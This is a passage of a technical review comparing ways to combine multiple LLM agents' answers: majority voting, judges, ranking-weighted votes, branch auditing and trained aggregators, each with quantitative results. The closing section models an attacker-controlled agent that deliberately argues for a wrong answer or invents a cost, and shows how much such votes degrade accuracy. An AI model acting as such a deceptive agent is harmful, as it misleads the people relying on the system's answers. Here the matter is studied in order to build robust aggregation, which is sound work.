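Let $m$ be the share of splits that have a correct minority. Let $r$ be the share of those that the judge recovers, and $w$ the share of the other splits in which it wrongly overturns the majority. Out of $S$ splits, the judge corrects $S\,m\,r$ answers and spoils $S\,(1-m)\,w$. It improves on the vote only if

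$$m\,r > (1-m)\,w, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad m > \frac{w}{r+w}.$$

If a judge picks the minority answer in half of the splits where the minority is correct, and in a tenth of the other splits, it beats majority voting only when the minority is correct in more than 16.7% of splits. When correct minorities are rare, even a small rate of wrong reversals cancels the gain.

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, provide the figures to test this. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six datasets for two rounds. The debates ended in 686 two-to-one splits, and the minority was right in 175 of them. GPT-4o then read each debate in full and chose an answer, with an instruction to weigh the reasoning and ignore the number of votes. The researchers also trained a small classifier to decide when to overrule the majority:

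| | GPT-4o as judge | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right reversals | 70 of 175 | 39 of 175 |
| Wrong reversals | 94 of 511 | 9 of 511 |
| Correct minorities recovered ($r$) | 40.0% | 22.3% |
| Other majorities overturned ($w$) | 18.4% | 1.8% |
| Value of $m$ needed to break even | 31.5% | 7.3% |
| Effect on accuracy over all 1,754 questions | −1.37 points | +1.71 points |

Since $m$ was 25.5%, the judge corrected 10.2% of the splits and spoiled 13.7%. With the same $r$, it would have broken even by overturning 13.7% of the other majorities instead of 18.4%.

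The value of $m$ ranged from 47.0% on CommonsenseQA to 14.0% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. If the judge's $r$ and $w$ had been the same on all six datasets, the judge would have helped on only two, CommonsenseQA and the science questions of ARC-Challenge. A developer who uses one judge for several kinds of question should estimate $m$ for each kind.

He and colleagues attribute the judge's losses to blind spots that it shares with the agents. The judge's age may matter as much. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is older than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the agents it judged, so the result is weak evidence about judges from 2026.

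The number of wrong reversals may also be too high. According to the paper, always siding with the minority produces 175 right reversals and 511 wrong ones, which add up to all 686 splits. A reversal therefore counts as wrong whenever the minority is wrong, even if the majority was wrong too and no correct answer was lost.

The results on GSM8K suggest that some splits were of this kind. If the majority had been right in all 60 GSM8K splits without a correct minority, the vote would have been right on 79% of the split questions but only 61% of the rest, so agreement would have been a sign of error. If more than 24 of the judge's 94 wrong reversals replaced one wrong answer with another, the judge improved on the vote.

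When both sides can be wrong, the condition becomes $m\,r > c\,w$, where $c$ is the share of splits with a correct majority and $w$ is the share of those majorities that the judge overturns.

### A classifier that overrules less often

The classifier gained more than the judge because it intervened in fewer splits, 48 compared with 164. It uses 22 features of each debate to estimate the probability that the minority is right, and the system overrules the majority only if that probability passes a threshold. Ten of the features describe how the agents argued, such as how often they changed their answers and whether the minority held its position throughout. Four describe the votes, and eight are GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning.

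Most of the gain didn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings. Without them, the classifier made 32 correct reversals and 7 wrong ones, which still raised accuracy by 1.43 points. The classifier did best on GSM8K, where all 11 of its reversals were correct. In mathematics, a minority often introduces a new calculation or points to a specific arithmetic error.

The gain of 1.71 points is probably too high. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting, especially on ARC-Challenge, which had only 33 splits. The best single threshold for all six datasets gains 1.08 points, but they chose it using the same predictions too.

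The classifier also had two advantages over the judge. It was trained on splits with known answers, and it could keep the majority answer when its confidence was low. In a fairer comparison, the judge would report its confidence and could overrule the majority only above a threshold set using labelled questions.

### Adding the judge's ranking to the vote

A system can use both a vote and a judge. Ji and colleagues combined them on 16,278 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each question many times, and the researchers drew five pools of eight from those answers. The same model then ranked the reasoning in each pool without seeing the final answers.

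Each answer received a weight of $(8-i)^t$, where $i$ is its position in the ranking, counted from zero. The answer with the largest total won. With $t=0$, all weights are equal and the rule is a plain vote. With $t=5$, first place outweighs the other seven places together, so the judge's first choice always wins.

With $t=2$, the weights from first place to last are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. If the judge ranks two right answers first and second, they outweigh a majority of six identical wrong answers by 113 to 91. A single right answer loses to seven identical wrong ones by 64 to 140, even if the judge ranks it first.

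| Rule | Accuracy over 81,390 pools |
|---|---|
| One answer picked at random | 42.53% |
| Majority vote | 63.82% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Vote weighted by the ranking, $t$ from 2 to 4 | 70.82–70.95% |

The combination beat both the vote and the judge. As the overruling condition predicts, the judge's advantage over the vote depended on how many agents were right. When between an eighth and five eighths of the collected answers were right, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 7.9 points. When more than five eighths but not all were right, it did 3.2 points worse.

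The judge's lead over voting also shrank as the pool grew, from 13.5 points with two answers to nothing with 16. The first figure overstates the judge's advantage, because when two answers differ, voting can only pick one at random.

The judge ranked answers least accurately on questions the agents nearly always got wrong, placing right answers below wrong ones more often than above them. This pattern remained when every pool had two right and six wrong answers, so the number of right answers in the pool doesn't fully explain it. Questions that agents rarely get right seem to produce wrong reasoning that is hard to distinguish from right reasoning.

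The vote in these experiments may have been unusually weak, even though the model dates from 2026. To vary its reasoning, the model was prompted to consider a different answer option each time. Its single answers were right only 42.5% of the time. About three quarters of the questions came from MMLU-Pro, and Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, scored 60.8% on a sample from that benchmark in experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues. The prompts may have drawn votes towards wrong options, which would make the judge's lead larger than it would be with ordinary agents.

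### Comparing reasoning only where it diverges

A judge that reads several complete solutions has to find the few lines in which they differ. Yang and colleagues built a system called AgentAuditor that finds those lines first:

1. Software cuts each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, so that the solutions form a tree that branches where the agents part ways.
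3. At the first fork, a model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, and picks the better branch.
4. The model repeats this at every later fork until one answer remains. The system can keep several branches open for a while, so that one early mistake doesn't eliminate the right answer.

In one example, six friends each eat six slices of cheese pizza and four of pepperoni. A cheese pizza has 12 slices and a pepperoni pizza has 8, so the friends need three of each, or six pizzas in total. One agent added the two kinds of slices together before converting them to pizzas. Another counted a seventh eater who wasn't in the problem. The vote returned a wrong answer, while AgentAuditor rejected each faulty branch at the step with the mistake.

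The researchers tested the system on pools from small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They reported separately how often each method kept a correct majority and how often it recovered a correct minority. The last column below applies the overruling condition to those two figures. It gives the share of correct minorities, among pools where either the majority or a minority is right, above which the method beats a vote:

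| Dataset and method | Correct majority kept | Correct minority recovered | Correct minorities needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, plain judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 60.8% |
| GSM8K, solving again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| GSM8K, AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 4.0% |
| AMC, plain judge | 83.3% | 72.7% | 18.6% |
| AMC, solving again | 75.0% | 3.6% | 87.3% |
| AMC, AgentAuditor | 91.7% | 81.8% | 9.2% |

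On GSM8K, the plain judge would beat a vote only if correct minorities outnumbered correct majorities. AgentAuditor would beat a vote with far fewer correct minorities than the plain judge needs, both on GSM8K and on AMC, a set of competition problems. The AMC figures are less certain, because all three scores for correct majorities are exact multiples of 1/12 and so may come from very few problems.

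AgentAuditor also used the fewest tokens of the three methods, because it doesn't read every solution in full. It used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for the plain judge and 2,046 for solving again.

Across four debate systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor averaged 59.5%, the vote 56.3% and the plain judge 55.8%. The gain was smaller with stronger agents. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B, whose votes were already right more than 92% of the time.

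Part of the advantage comes from training, since Yang and colleagues had trained AgentAuditor's model on questions with known answers. On MuSiQue and TriviaQA, they also tested a version that relied on the prompt alone:

| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8% | 59.9% |
| Plain judge | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| AgentAuditor, prompt only | 32.3% | 60.9% |
| AgentAuditor, trained | 34.2% | 63.4% |

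Comparing branches added 2.5 points to the vote on MuSiQue and 1.1 on TriviaQA, and training added another 1.9 and 2.4.

The MuSiQue results also show that counting every unsuccessful reversal as a loss can be misleading. Only 25.8% of the trained system's reversals led to a right answer, yet it beat the vote by 4.4 points. The published rates imply about 730 reversals, of which roughly 190 corrected an error, 80 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 460 replaced one wrong answer with another.

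Yang and colleagues also warn that a judge may choose a branch because many more agents support it, even when its evidence is weaker. They therefore train the judge on pairs of branches in which the more popular one is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that the judge can't succeed by following the majority. They don't measure how strong the bias is or how much this part of the training contributes. Their prompt includes an instruction to ignore popularity but still lists how many agents support each branch.

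### Is it the judging or a stronger judge?

A strong model that judges weak agents may improve the result simply because it can answer the questions itself. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) uses the same judge for agents of very different ability, which makes it possible to check this.

Their judge, GPT-5-mini, gives each argument 0 to 5 points on eight criteria: factual grounding, logical structure, quality of evidence, clarity, relevance of the premises, sufficiency of the premises, handling of counterarguments, and specificity. The software adds up the points for each argument and averages the totals for each answer. If the three arguments for supplier A score 22, 24 and 26 out of 40, A gets 24. If supplier B has a single argument that scores 34, B beats A, because the number of supporters doesn't count.

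If the agents are unanimous after the first round, the debate ends without the judge. Otherwise they refine their arguments, and the judge scores them again. The judge's choice stands only if the same answer comes first both times. If not, the system uses a majority rule.

Most of these criteria measure how well an answer is argued. The judge has no outside source for checking facts, so an answer that invents a maintenance fee and gives an exact amount could score well on evidence and specificity.

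The results below are for three agents on 100 MMLU questions, averaged over five runs:

| Debating model | One agent | Majority rule | With GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 55.0% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6% | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

The judge added 6.8 points to the weakest panel and nothing when GPT-5-mini judged a panel of its own copies. On MMLU-Pro, it added 0.6 points to the GPT-5-mini panel, which is less than one question. GPT-5-mini alone scored 90.8% (last row), far above any panel of weaker models that it judged, so a developer with access to it would have done better to ask it directly.

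Ji and colleagues saw a similar pattern when DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged pools of 16 answers from another model, Mimo v2.5. With Mimo's reasoning turned off, the vote scored 20.3% and the judge 57.7%. With it turned on, the vote scored 61.8% and the judge 64.8%. Most of the judge's apparent value in the first case came from the agents' weakness.

Judging can help even when the judge is no stronger than the model that answers. In the main experiment by Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked its own answers and beat the vote by 5.2 points, though the prompts may have weakened that vote. Singh and colleagues also used the answering model as the judge in their comparisons. Checking a solution can be easier than producing one, so a model may recognise a right answer that it rarely produces. A test needs to measure the judge's accuracy when it answers alone to separate this benefit from the judge's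 own knowledge.

### When every candidate is wrong

When every agent's first answer is wrong, debate can still reach the right one, but a judge that only picks among those answers cannot. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with this kind of judging on optimization problems. In these tasks, a model turns a written business problem into equations and code, and a program called a solver computes the best plan.

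Two teams, one running GPT-4o and the other DeepSeek-V3, first solved each problem separately. In the debate condition, each team then saw the other's formulation and solver result and revised its own, for up to three rounds or until the results agreed. In the other two conditions, a judge chose between the teams' initial solutions. One judge was DeepSeek-V3, and the other was GenPRM, a model trained to assess reasoning on such problems.

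| Benchmark | GPT-4o team | DeepSeek-V3 team | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | GenPRM as judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexLP | 79.3% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 79.3% | 81.1% |
| IndustryOR | 60.0% | 71.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| OPT-Principled | 32.0% | 63.0% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |

Debate had the best score on all three benchmarks. On IndustryOR and OPT-Principled, both judges did worse than the better team alone.

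Lin and colleagues also break down the OPT-Principled results by which teams were right at first. Both teams were wrong on 34% of the problems. Debate recovered 8 of every 34 of these, and the judges recovered none. Exactly one team was right on another 30%. Of every 30 of these, debate ended with the right answer on 26, the GenPRM judge on 23 and the DeepSeek-V3 judge on 16. Always choosing the DeepSeek-V3 team's answer would have been right on 24, more than either judge.

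Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, who also found that picking an answer beat blending several on open-ended tasks, offer a way to express how good a judge's choices are. Let $M$ be the average quality of a random pick, $O$ the quality of a perfect pick and $Q$ the quality of the judge's picks. The quality of the selector is then

$$s = \frac{Q-M}{O-M},$$

which is 0 for random choice and 1 for a perfect judge. In the breakdown for OPT-Principled, a random pick would be right on 51% of the problems and a perfect pick on 66%. This gives 0.07 for DeepSeek-V3 as judge, 0.53 for GenPRM and 0.60 for always choosing the DeepSeek-V3 team. Debate reaches 1.27, which is possible only because it can produce new answers.

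These values are approximate. The breakdown implies that the teams were right on 42% and 60% of the problems, but the table gives 32% and 63%. The final scores of the debate and both judges do match the table.

Unlike agents in most debate experiments, the teams could also see what the solver returned for each formulation and consult a memory of earlier disagreements. Without that memory, the debate scored 67% on OPT-Principled instead of 70%.

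Even with the solver's results, the teams could be slow to agree. One problem asked for the cheapest mix of two paints sold in cans. The DeepSeek-V3 team allowed fractions of a can and found a cost of $68.06, while the GPT-4o team required whole cans and found $78.00. After reading each other's work, the teams swapped positions, then swapped back, and agreed on the correct $78.00 only in the third round.

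## Letting an aggregator write a new answer

Synthesis is most useful when different agents have different parts of the right answer. Suppose in the supplier case one agent includes the maintenance fee but misses a discount, and another does the reverse. A judge can only return one of their wrong totals, while an aggregator can include both items in one calculation.

### One pass, several layers or repeated rounds

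The simplest design uses a single model call, with a prompt containing the question, all the answers and an instruction to write a better one. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, warn the aggregator that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct. The aggregator's task is to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas.

Mixture-of-Agents repeats this step in layers. If $x$ is the question and $y_{i-1,1}, \ldots, y_{i-1,n}$ are the answers from the previous layer, then model $j$ in layer $i$ writes

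$$y_{i,j} = A_{i,j}(x,\; y_{i-1,1}, \ldots, y_{i-1,n}).$$

The last layer needs only one model, so six models in three layers make 13 calls per question. Wang and colleagues found that a model can be good at supplying answers but poor at combining them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, WizardLM 8x22B scored 63.8% as the source of the answers but 52.9% as the aggregator, while Qwen1.5-110B scored 56.7% as the source and 61.3% as the aggregator.

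Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, use one model and many rounds:

1. The model answers the question $N$ times.
2. The software draws $K$ of these answers at random, and the model reads them and writes a new one. It does this $N$ times, with a fresh draw each time.
3. The $N$ new answers replace the old ones, and step 2 starts again.
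4. After the last round, the software returns one answer at random or takes a majority vote.

Each call reads only $K$ answers, so the pool can be too large to fit in one prompt. If $K$ is close to the pool size $N$, a line of reasoning that appears in several answers soon takes over the pool, even if it is wrong. A larger $N$ keeps more variety, but good reasoning then needs more rounds to spread.

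With $N = 16$, $K = 4$ and ten steps, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, from 37.8% for a single answer to 59.3%. It takes about 160 calls per puzzle, so this gain doesn't show whether combining uses the calls better than voting would. Venkatraman and colleagues compared the two methods on the same budget using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On AIME 2025, the recursive method scored 73.2% and a majority vote 68.3%. On HMMT 2025, a contest run by Harvard and MIT, the scores were 47.6% and 35.0%.

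### Copying, joining or solving afresh

An aggregator can reach a right answer by copying one from the pool, joining correct parts of several answers, or solving the problem afresh. When every answer in the pool is wrong and the output is right, the aggregator may have joined correct parts, or it may have succeeded because the model had one more attempt at the problem.

In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) measured how much that extra attempt helps. Qwen3-4B first produced many solutions to the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. Farmanfarmaian sorted them into 472 sets of four, according to how many of the four were right. The same model then either read a set and wrote a new answer, or tried the problem again without seeing any earlier solution. Both conditions used the same settings and limit on output length.

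| Right answers among the four | Synthesis | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all four answers were wrong, the aggregator still got 15.5% right, but the model did better in fresh attempts, without seeing those answers. Reading them therefore did harm on balance, and the 15.5% is not evidence that the aggregator was joining answers. The fresh attempts improve down the table because the problems with more right answers are easier.

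Only two of the differences are statistically significant. Compared with a fresh attempt, reading the pool lowered accuracy when no answer in it was right and raised accuracy when two or more were. The loss was barely significant (adjusted p = 0.0236, against a threshold of 0.025) and depends on about 20 problems where the two methods differed. The 24-point gain with one right answer was not significant (p = 0.0755). The vote's 7-point lead over synthesis with two or more right answers was not significant either, as the vote did better on ten problems and synthesis on four.

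The aggregator seems to have copied often. On AIME, when all four answers were wrong and the aggregator was wrong too, its answer matched one of the four 84.5% of the time. Wrong fresh attempts matched one of the four by coincidence 37.1% of the time. The aggregator also wrote much less, averaging 1,737 tokens compared with 8,310 for a fresh attempt.

However, the wrong answers may not be the main cause of the loss. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the four solutions with solutions to unrelated problems, accuracy fell 16.4 points below that of a fresh attempt, about the same drop as with the real solutions. A long prompt full of finished solutions may be enough to make the model write a short reply instead of working through the problem.

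The model could join parts of answers when the task was simple enough. In a constructed test, the right answer was the sum of two numbers, and two wrong solutions each supplied one of them. Synthesis scored 76.7%, while a fresh attempt scored zero. The test doesn't measure how often this happens on real problems. When two or more answers were right, showing the aggregator the full solutions instead of the bare answers added only 0.8 points when the last answer in each reply was scored. The gain may have been so small because the aggregator was copying an answer it had been shown.

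These results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, tested on two mathematics contests in a single pass without special training. The software also cut off each solution at its first stated answer, which removed any later corrections. Larger models may make better use of what they read.

Nobody knows in advance how many answers in a pool are right, so a developer has to compare the methods over a realistic mix of questions. Suppose 10% of the pools contain no right answer, 10% contain one and 80% contain two or more. At the rates in the table, synthesis would be right 79.2% of the time and the vote 78.4%. If the shares were 5%, 5% and 90%, the vote would be ahead, with 87.2% against 84.0%. Like a judge that overrules the majority, synthesis helps only if the majority is wrong often enough. *PoTRE* (2026) reports a similarly small difference with Gemini 3 Flash on HLE, a set of expert-level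 questions, where a structured form of synthesis scored 39.8% and a majority vote run by a model scored 38.1%.

### Training an aggregator to find correct minorities

Zhao and colleagues trained a small aggregator, AggLM, to do better than the vote when the majority is wrong. They had Qwen3-1.7B solve about 40,000 mathematics problems many times and grouped the solutions in sets of eight. They then trained a copy of the same model to read each set and write a final answer, rewarding it when the answer was correct.

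The mix of training examples affects how well the aggregator learns. Zhao and colleagues call a set of answers hard if its most common answer is wrong. An aggregator trained only on hard sets is seldom right, so it seldom receives a reward. Including every easy set gives it too little practice at finding a correct answer in the minority. On AIME 2024, training on hard sets alone gave 64.2% and training on all the sets gave 66.2%, both little better than the untrained model's 63.6%. Training on all the hard sets and half as many easy ones gave 70.7%.

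| Test | One answer | Majority vote of eight | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | At least one of the eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

Without training, synthesis scored lower than the vote on both AIME tests and only slightly higher on HMMT. AggLM beat the vote on all four tests, by 2.8 to 5.4 points, and its lead was largest when the most popular answer had few votes. Training the original model on the same problems gave much smaller gains and made it slightly worse on AIME 2024, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the improvement. AggLM also beat the vote on answers from the larger Qwen3-8B, though by only about a point on the two AIME tests. Each test has 30 problems,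 all in mathematics.

On AIME 2024, AggLM wrote about 3,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 10,000 for a new solution. On three of the four tests, AggLM with eight solutions beat a majority vote over sixteen.

One of the published examples shows why the fresh-attempt control is useful. The problem asked for a number derived from the area of a region in space, and all eight solutions were wrong. AggLM calculated 510, noted that the solutions gave 15, 28 and 508, leaned towards 508, and finally kept 510, which was correct. Zhao and colleagues present this as combining useful strategies from several solutions. But the model may equally have solved the problem on its own, and they didn't test how often it would do so without seeing the solutions.

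Venkatraman and colleagues found that ordinary training, which rewards a model only for solving problems directly, can make it worse at combining answers. This training sometimes lowered the model's score when they ran it recursively. They fixed this by adding training examples that contained several candidate solutions.

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) argues for training a selector instead. It cites earlier evidence that synthesis often just copies one of its inputs, in which case being able to write a new answer adds little. A selector is also easier to train, because the developer can mark every candidate right or wrong once, before training starts, whereas each newly written answer needs its own check.

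### Mixing models or sampling the best one

Wang and colleagues favoured combining answers from several models over combining repeated answers from one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator scored 61.3% when given six answers from six different models and 56.7% when all six came from a single model.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, found the opposite. They used the same aggregator but drew all six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, and called the method Self-MoA. It scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture and 53.1% for WizardLM alone.

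The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues don't name the single model used for their 56.7% result, but they report the same score for Qwen1.5-110B as the source of the answers. In the same table, WizardLM scores 63.8% in that role, higher than the mixture's 61.3%. So in both papers, the mixture beat repeated answers from a weaker model but lost to repeated answers from the best one.

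Li and colleagues also tested three small models, each specialising in a different subject. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers, with the general-purpose model Qwen2-7B as the aggregator. CRUX is a test of reasoning about short programs, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
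| Six answers from the specialist | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

Combining six answers from the specialist scored higher than combining any mixture on all three tests, though only slightly higher on MMLU. On MATH, both forms of synthesis did worse than asking the specialist once. The aggregator was weaker at mathematics than the model whose answers it was rewriting. When the mathematics specialist combined its own answers, it scored 69.8%.

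Across more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that synthesis benefits from both better and more varied answers, but is more sensitive to quality. Adding a weak model for variety therefore often makes the result worse. Their method depends on knowing which model is best for the question. When they merged the three subjects into one test, two of the mixtures scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

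### How good a selector has to be

Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that the aggregation rule decides whether mixing helps. Their argument rearranges the earlier formula for selector quality $s$. If a random pick from a mixed team's answers has average quality $M$ and a perfect pick has $O$, a selector of quality $s$ delivers

$$Q = s\,O + (1-s)\,M.$$

Let $\mu$ be the average quality of the strongest model on its own. The mixed team is worth using if $Q > \mu$. Solving for $s$ gives the threshold

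$$s^* = \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}.$$

Suppose the strongest model averages 70 points out of 100. Two weaker models bring the team's average down to 60, but the best of the three answers averages 80. The threshold is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. A selector with $s = 0.7$ averages 74 points, so the team beats the strongest model. With $s = 0.3$ it averages 66, so the developer would do better to use the strongest model alone.

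The formula assumes that repeated answers from the strongest model are all equally good, so that choosing among them gains nothing. That is often untrue. If the best of three such answers averages $H$, the same selector can be put to work on them too, and the mixed team wins only if

$$s > \frac{\mu - M}{(\mu - M) + (O - H)}.$$

With $H = 75$ in the example, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

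Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that synthesis is a rule with $s$ near zero, because blending gives up the advantage of a standout answer. This is a strong assumption, since a newly written answer can also be better than any answer in the pool.

They tested it on 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging to ethics. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. Depending on the condition, a panel of three other models picked one, the agents voted, or Claude Sonnet wrote a synthesis. The same panel then compared the result with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means that the two were equally good. Because the panel was scoring its own picks, the researchers repeated the scoring with judges that had taken no part in the selection:

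| Team and rule | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, panel picks | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Mixed team, agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed team, synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three Opus answers, panel picks | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini and the weaker Claude Haiku, panel picks | 0.929 | 0.726 |

The order of the methods barely changed, but the differences shrank by half or more. The gap between picking and synthesis fell 53%, from 0.631 to 0.299, and the gap between picking and voting fell 67%. The independent scores are not very reliable, because they come from two judges that called most comparisons a tie. The researchers dropped a third judge that had called a tie 99.6% of the time.

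Synthesis may also have scored low because Claude Sonnet wrote it, while the panel compared it with an answer from Opus, Anthropic's larger model. A weaker model could lose that comparison regardless of which answers it had read. Having Opus write the synthesis, or scoring an answer that Sonnet wrote alone, would separate the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues had already run a comparison of this kind, in which one model, Qwen1.5-110B, either picked one of six answers or wrote a synthesis of them. Synthesis did clearly better on AlpacaEval 2.0. Maryanskyy and colleagues overlook this result when they say that neither side of the dispute had varied the aggregation rule. They call their own explanation a hypothesis. The choice of model for repeated sampling explains the conflict more simply.

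### A study in which deliberation lost to picking a draft

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) also favours a simple pick. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, drafted answers to 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o chose the best of the five drafts. The three alternatives were a ranking by GPT-4o-mini, scores from GPT-4o-mini on several criteria, and a debate in which an agent defended each draft before GPT-4o chose a winner.

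The baseline won on 82.5% of questions, the debate on 13.8%, the ranking on 3.2% and the scoring on 0.6%. The debate used 2.5 times as many tokens as the baseline.

Kaushal and Singh attribute the result partly to information lost when agents merge several drafts. But all four of their methods end by returning one of the drafts, so the study didn't test synthesis. It also overstates the case for the baseline, because GPT-4o both chose the baseline's draft and decided which method had won, and a model is likely to agree with its own earlier choice. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the answers instead, it agreed with 78.1% of the baseline's wins, so self-agreement probably doesn't fully explain the baseline's lead. A cautious reading is that one comparison by a stronger model beat rankings and scores by a weaker one, and that adding a debate didn't help.

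### When good material is spread over several attempts

Synthesis has a clearer advantage on long research tasks. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had a model research each question eight times with web search or a document collection. The logs of eight attempts are too long for one prompt, so their aggregator, AggAgent, reads them selectively. It first compares the eight final answers, then searches individual logs by keyword, reads the passages relevant to any disagreement, and writes a new answer. It can't search the web itself.

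The researchers tested three open models, GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5. In each test, the same model did the research and combined the answers. The scores below are averages over the three models. BrowseComp requires one hard-to-find fact, and DeepSearchQA requires a complete list. HealthBench-Hard and ResearchRubrics require long answers, which a model grades against a list of criteria.

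| Test | One attempt | Attempt with the highest stated confidence | Synthesis of final answers | AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 39.3 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 63.3 |
| DeepSearchQA | 45.4 | 52.2 | 56.9 | 60.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 10.4 | 10.6 | 21.3 | 26.8 |
| ResearchRubrics | 39.3 | 39.7 | 41.0 | 46.7 |

On BrowseComp, where an attempt either finds the fact or doesn't, picking the most confident attempt did nearly as well as synthesis. On the two tests with long answers, picking by confidence gained almost nothing. Stated confidence is a poor guide there, so Lee and colleagues also ran a version of AggAgent that read the logs in the same way but had to return one existing answer. It was competitive on the search tasks but far behind on the long answers. They suggest this is because no single attempt was best throughout. One might cover the risks of a treatment well and another the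 dosage, so choosing either answer loses the better part of the other. Longer answers can also satisfy more grading criteria, which may account for part of the gain from synthesis.

Selective reading of the logs added 5.7% to the cost of the eight attempts, while summarising every log first added 41%. When AggAgent failed on a question that some attempt had answered correctly, it had usually found the decisive evidence but misread or ignored it. This happened in about two thirds of 19 such cases on HLE with MiniMax-M2.5.

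The council built by Wu and colleagues, in which Grok 4.6 combines three other models' answers in two stages, gives a test with models of 2026. On 100 research questions, answered without web access and graded by a DeepSeek model, the average scores were:

| System | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 64.8 |
| Grok 4.6 combining the three answers in one call | 69.1 |
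| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.5 |
| Council, in two stages | 71.0 |
| Best of the three answers, chosen after grading | 72.3 |

Grok's score when answering alone is the control for the effect of a fresh attempt. Grok scored about 20 points higher when it had the three answers to work from, so here those answers contributed far more than the extra attempt. But the council did no measurably better than Claude Opus 5 alone, and a perfect selector would have beaten the council by 1.4 points. A developer who already knew that Opus was the strongest of the three could have skipped the other four calls.

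The council's 1.9-point lead over a single combining call is doubtful because it comes entirely from the 32 questions where the provider reported different versions of Grok for the two methods. On the other 68 questions, where the reported versions matched, the single call led by 1.7 points. The council also generated three times as many tokens to combine the answers.

Wu and colleagues also checked which points from the three answers reached the final text. The council kept 99.1% of the grading points that all three answers had met, 85.7% of those that two had met, and 51.1% of those that only one had met. For the single call, the figures were 97.4%, 79.6% and 43.7%. The council almost never added a correct point of its own, meeting only 2.3% of the grading points that all three answers had missed.

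## Limiting the damage from one faulty agent

An agent can fail by giving no answer, by making an honest mistake, or by deliberately arguing for a wrong answer. In the supplier case, it might crash before it replies, misread a price list, or, if an attacker controls it, invent a maintenance fee. The damage depends on how the agent fails and on whether the other agents read its answer before choosing theirs.

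### Silent, mistaken and deceptive agents

Silence does the least harm to a vote. Suppose seven independent agents are each right 70% of the time on a question with two options, and then one or two of them fail. With a coin toss for ties, the majority's accuracy is:

| Faulty agents among the seven | They stay silent | They guess at random | They always vote for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
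| None | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| One | 83.7% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Two | 83.7% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

An agent that guesses does the same harm as one that stays silent, because its vote matters only when the other six are tied. An agent that always votes for the wrong answer lowers accuracy by 13 points, but an attacker needs to know the right answer to do this reliably.

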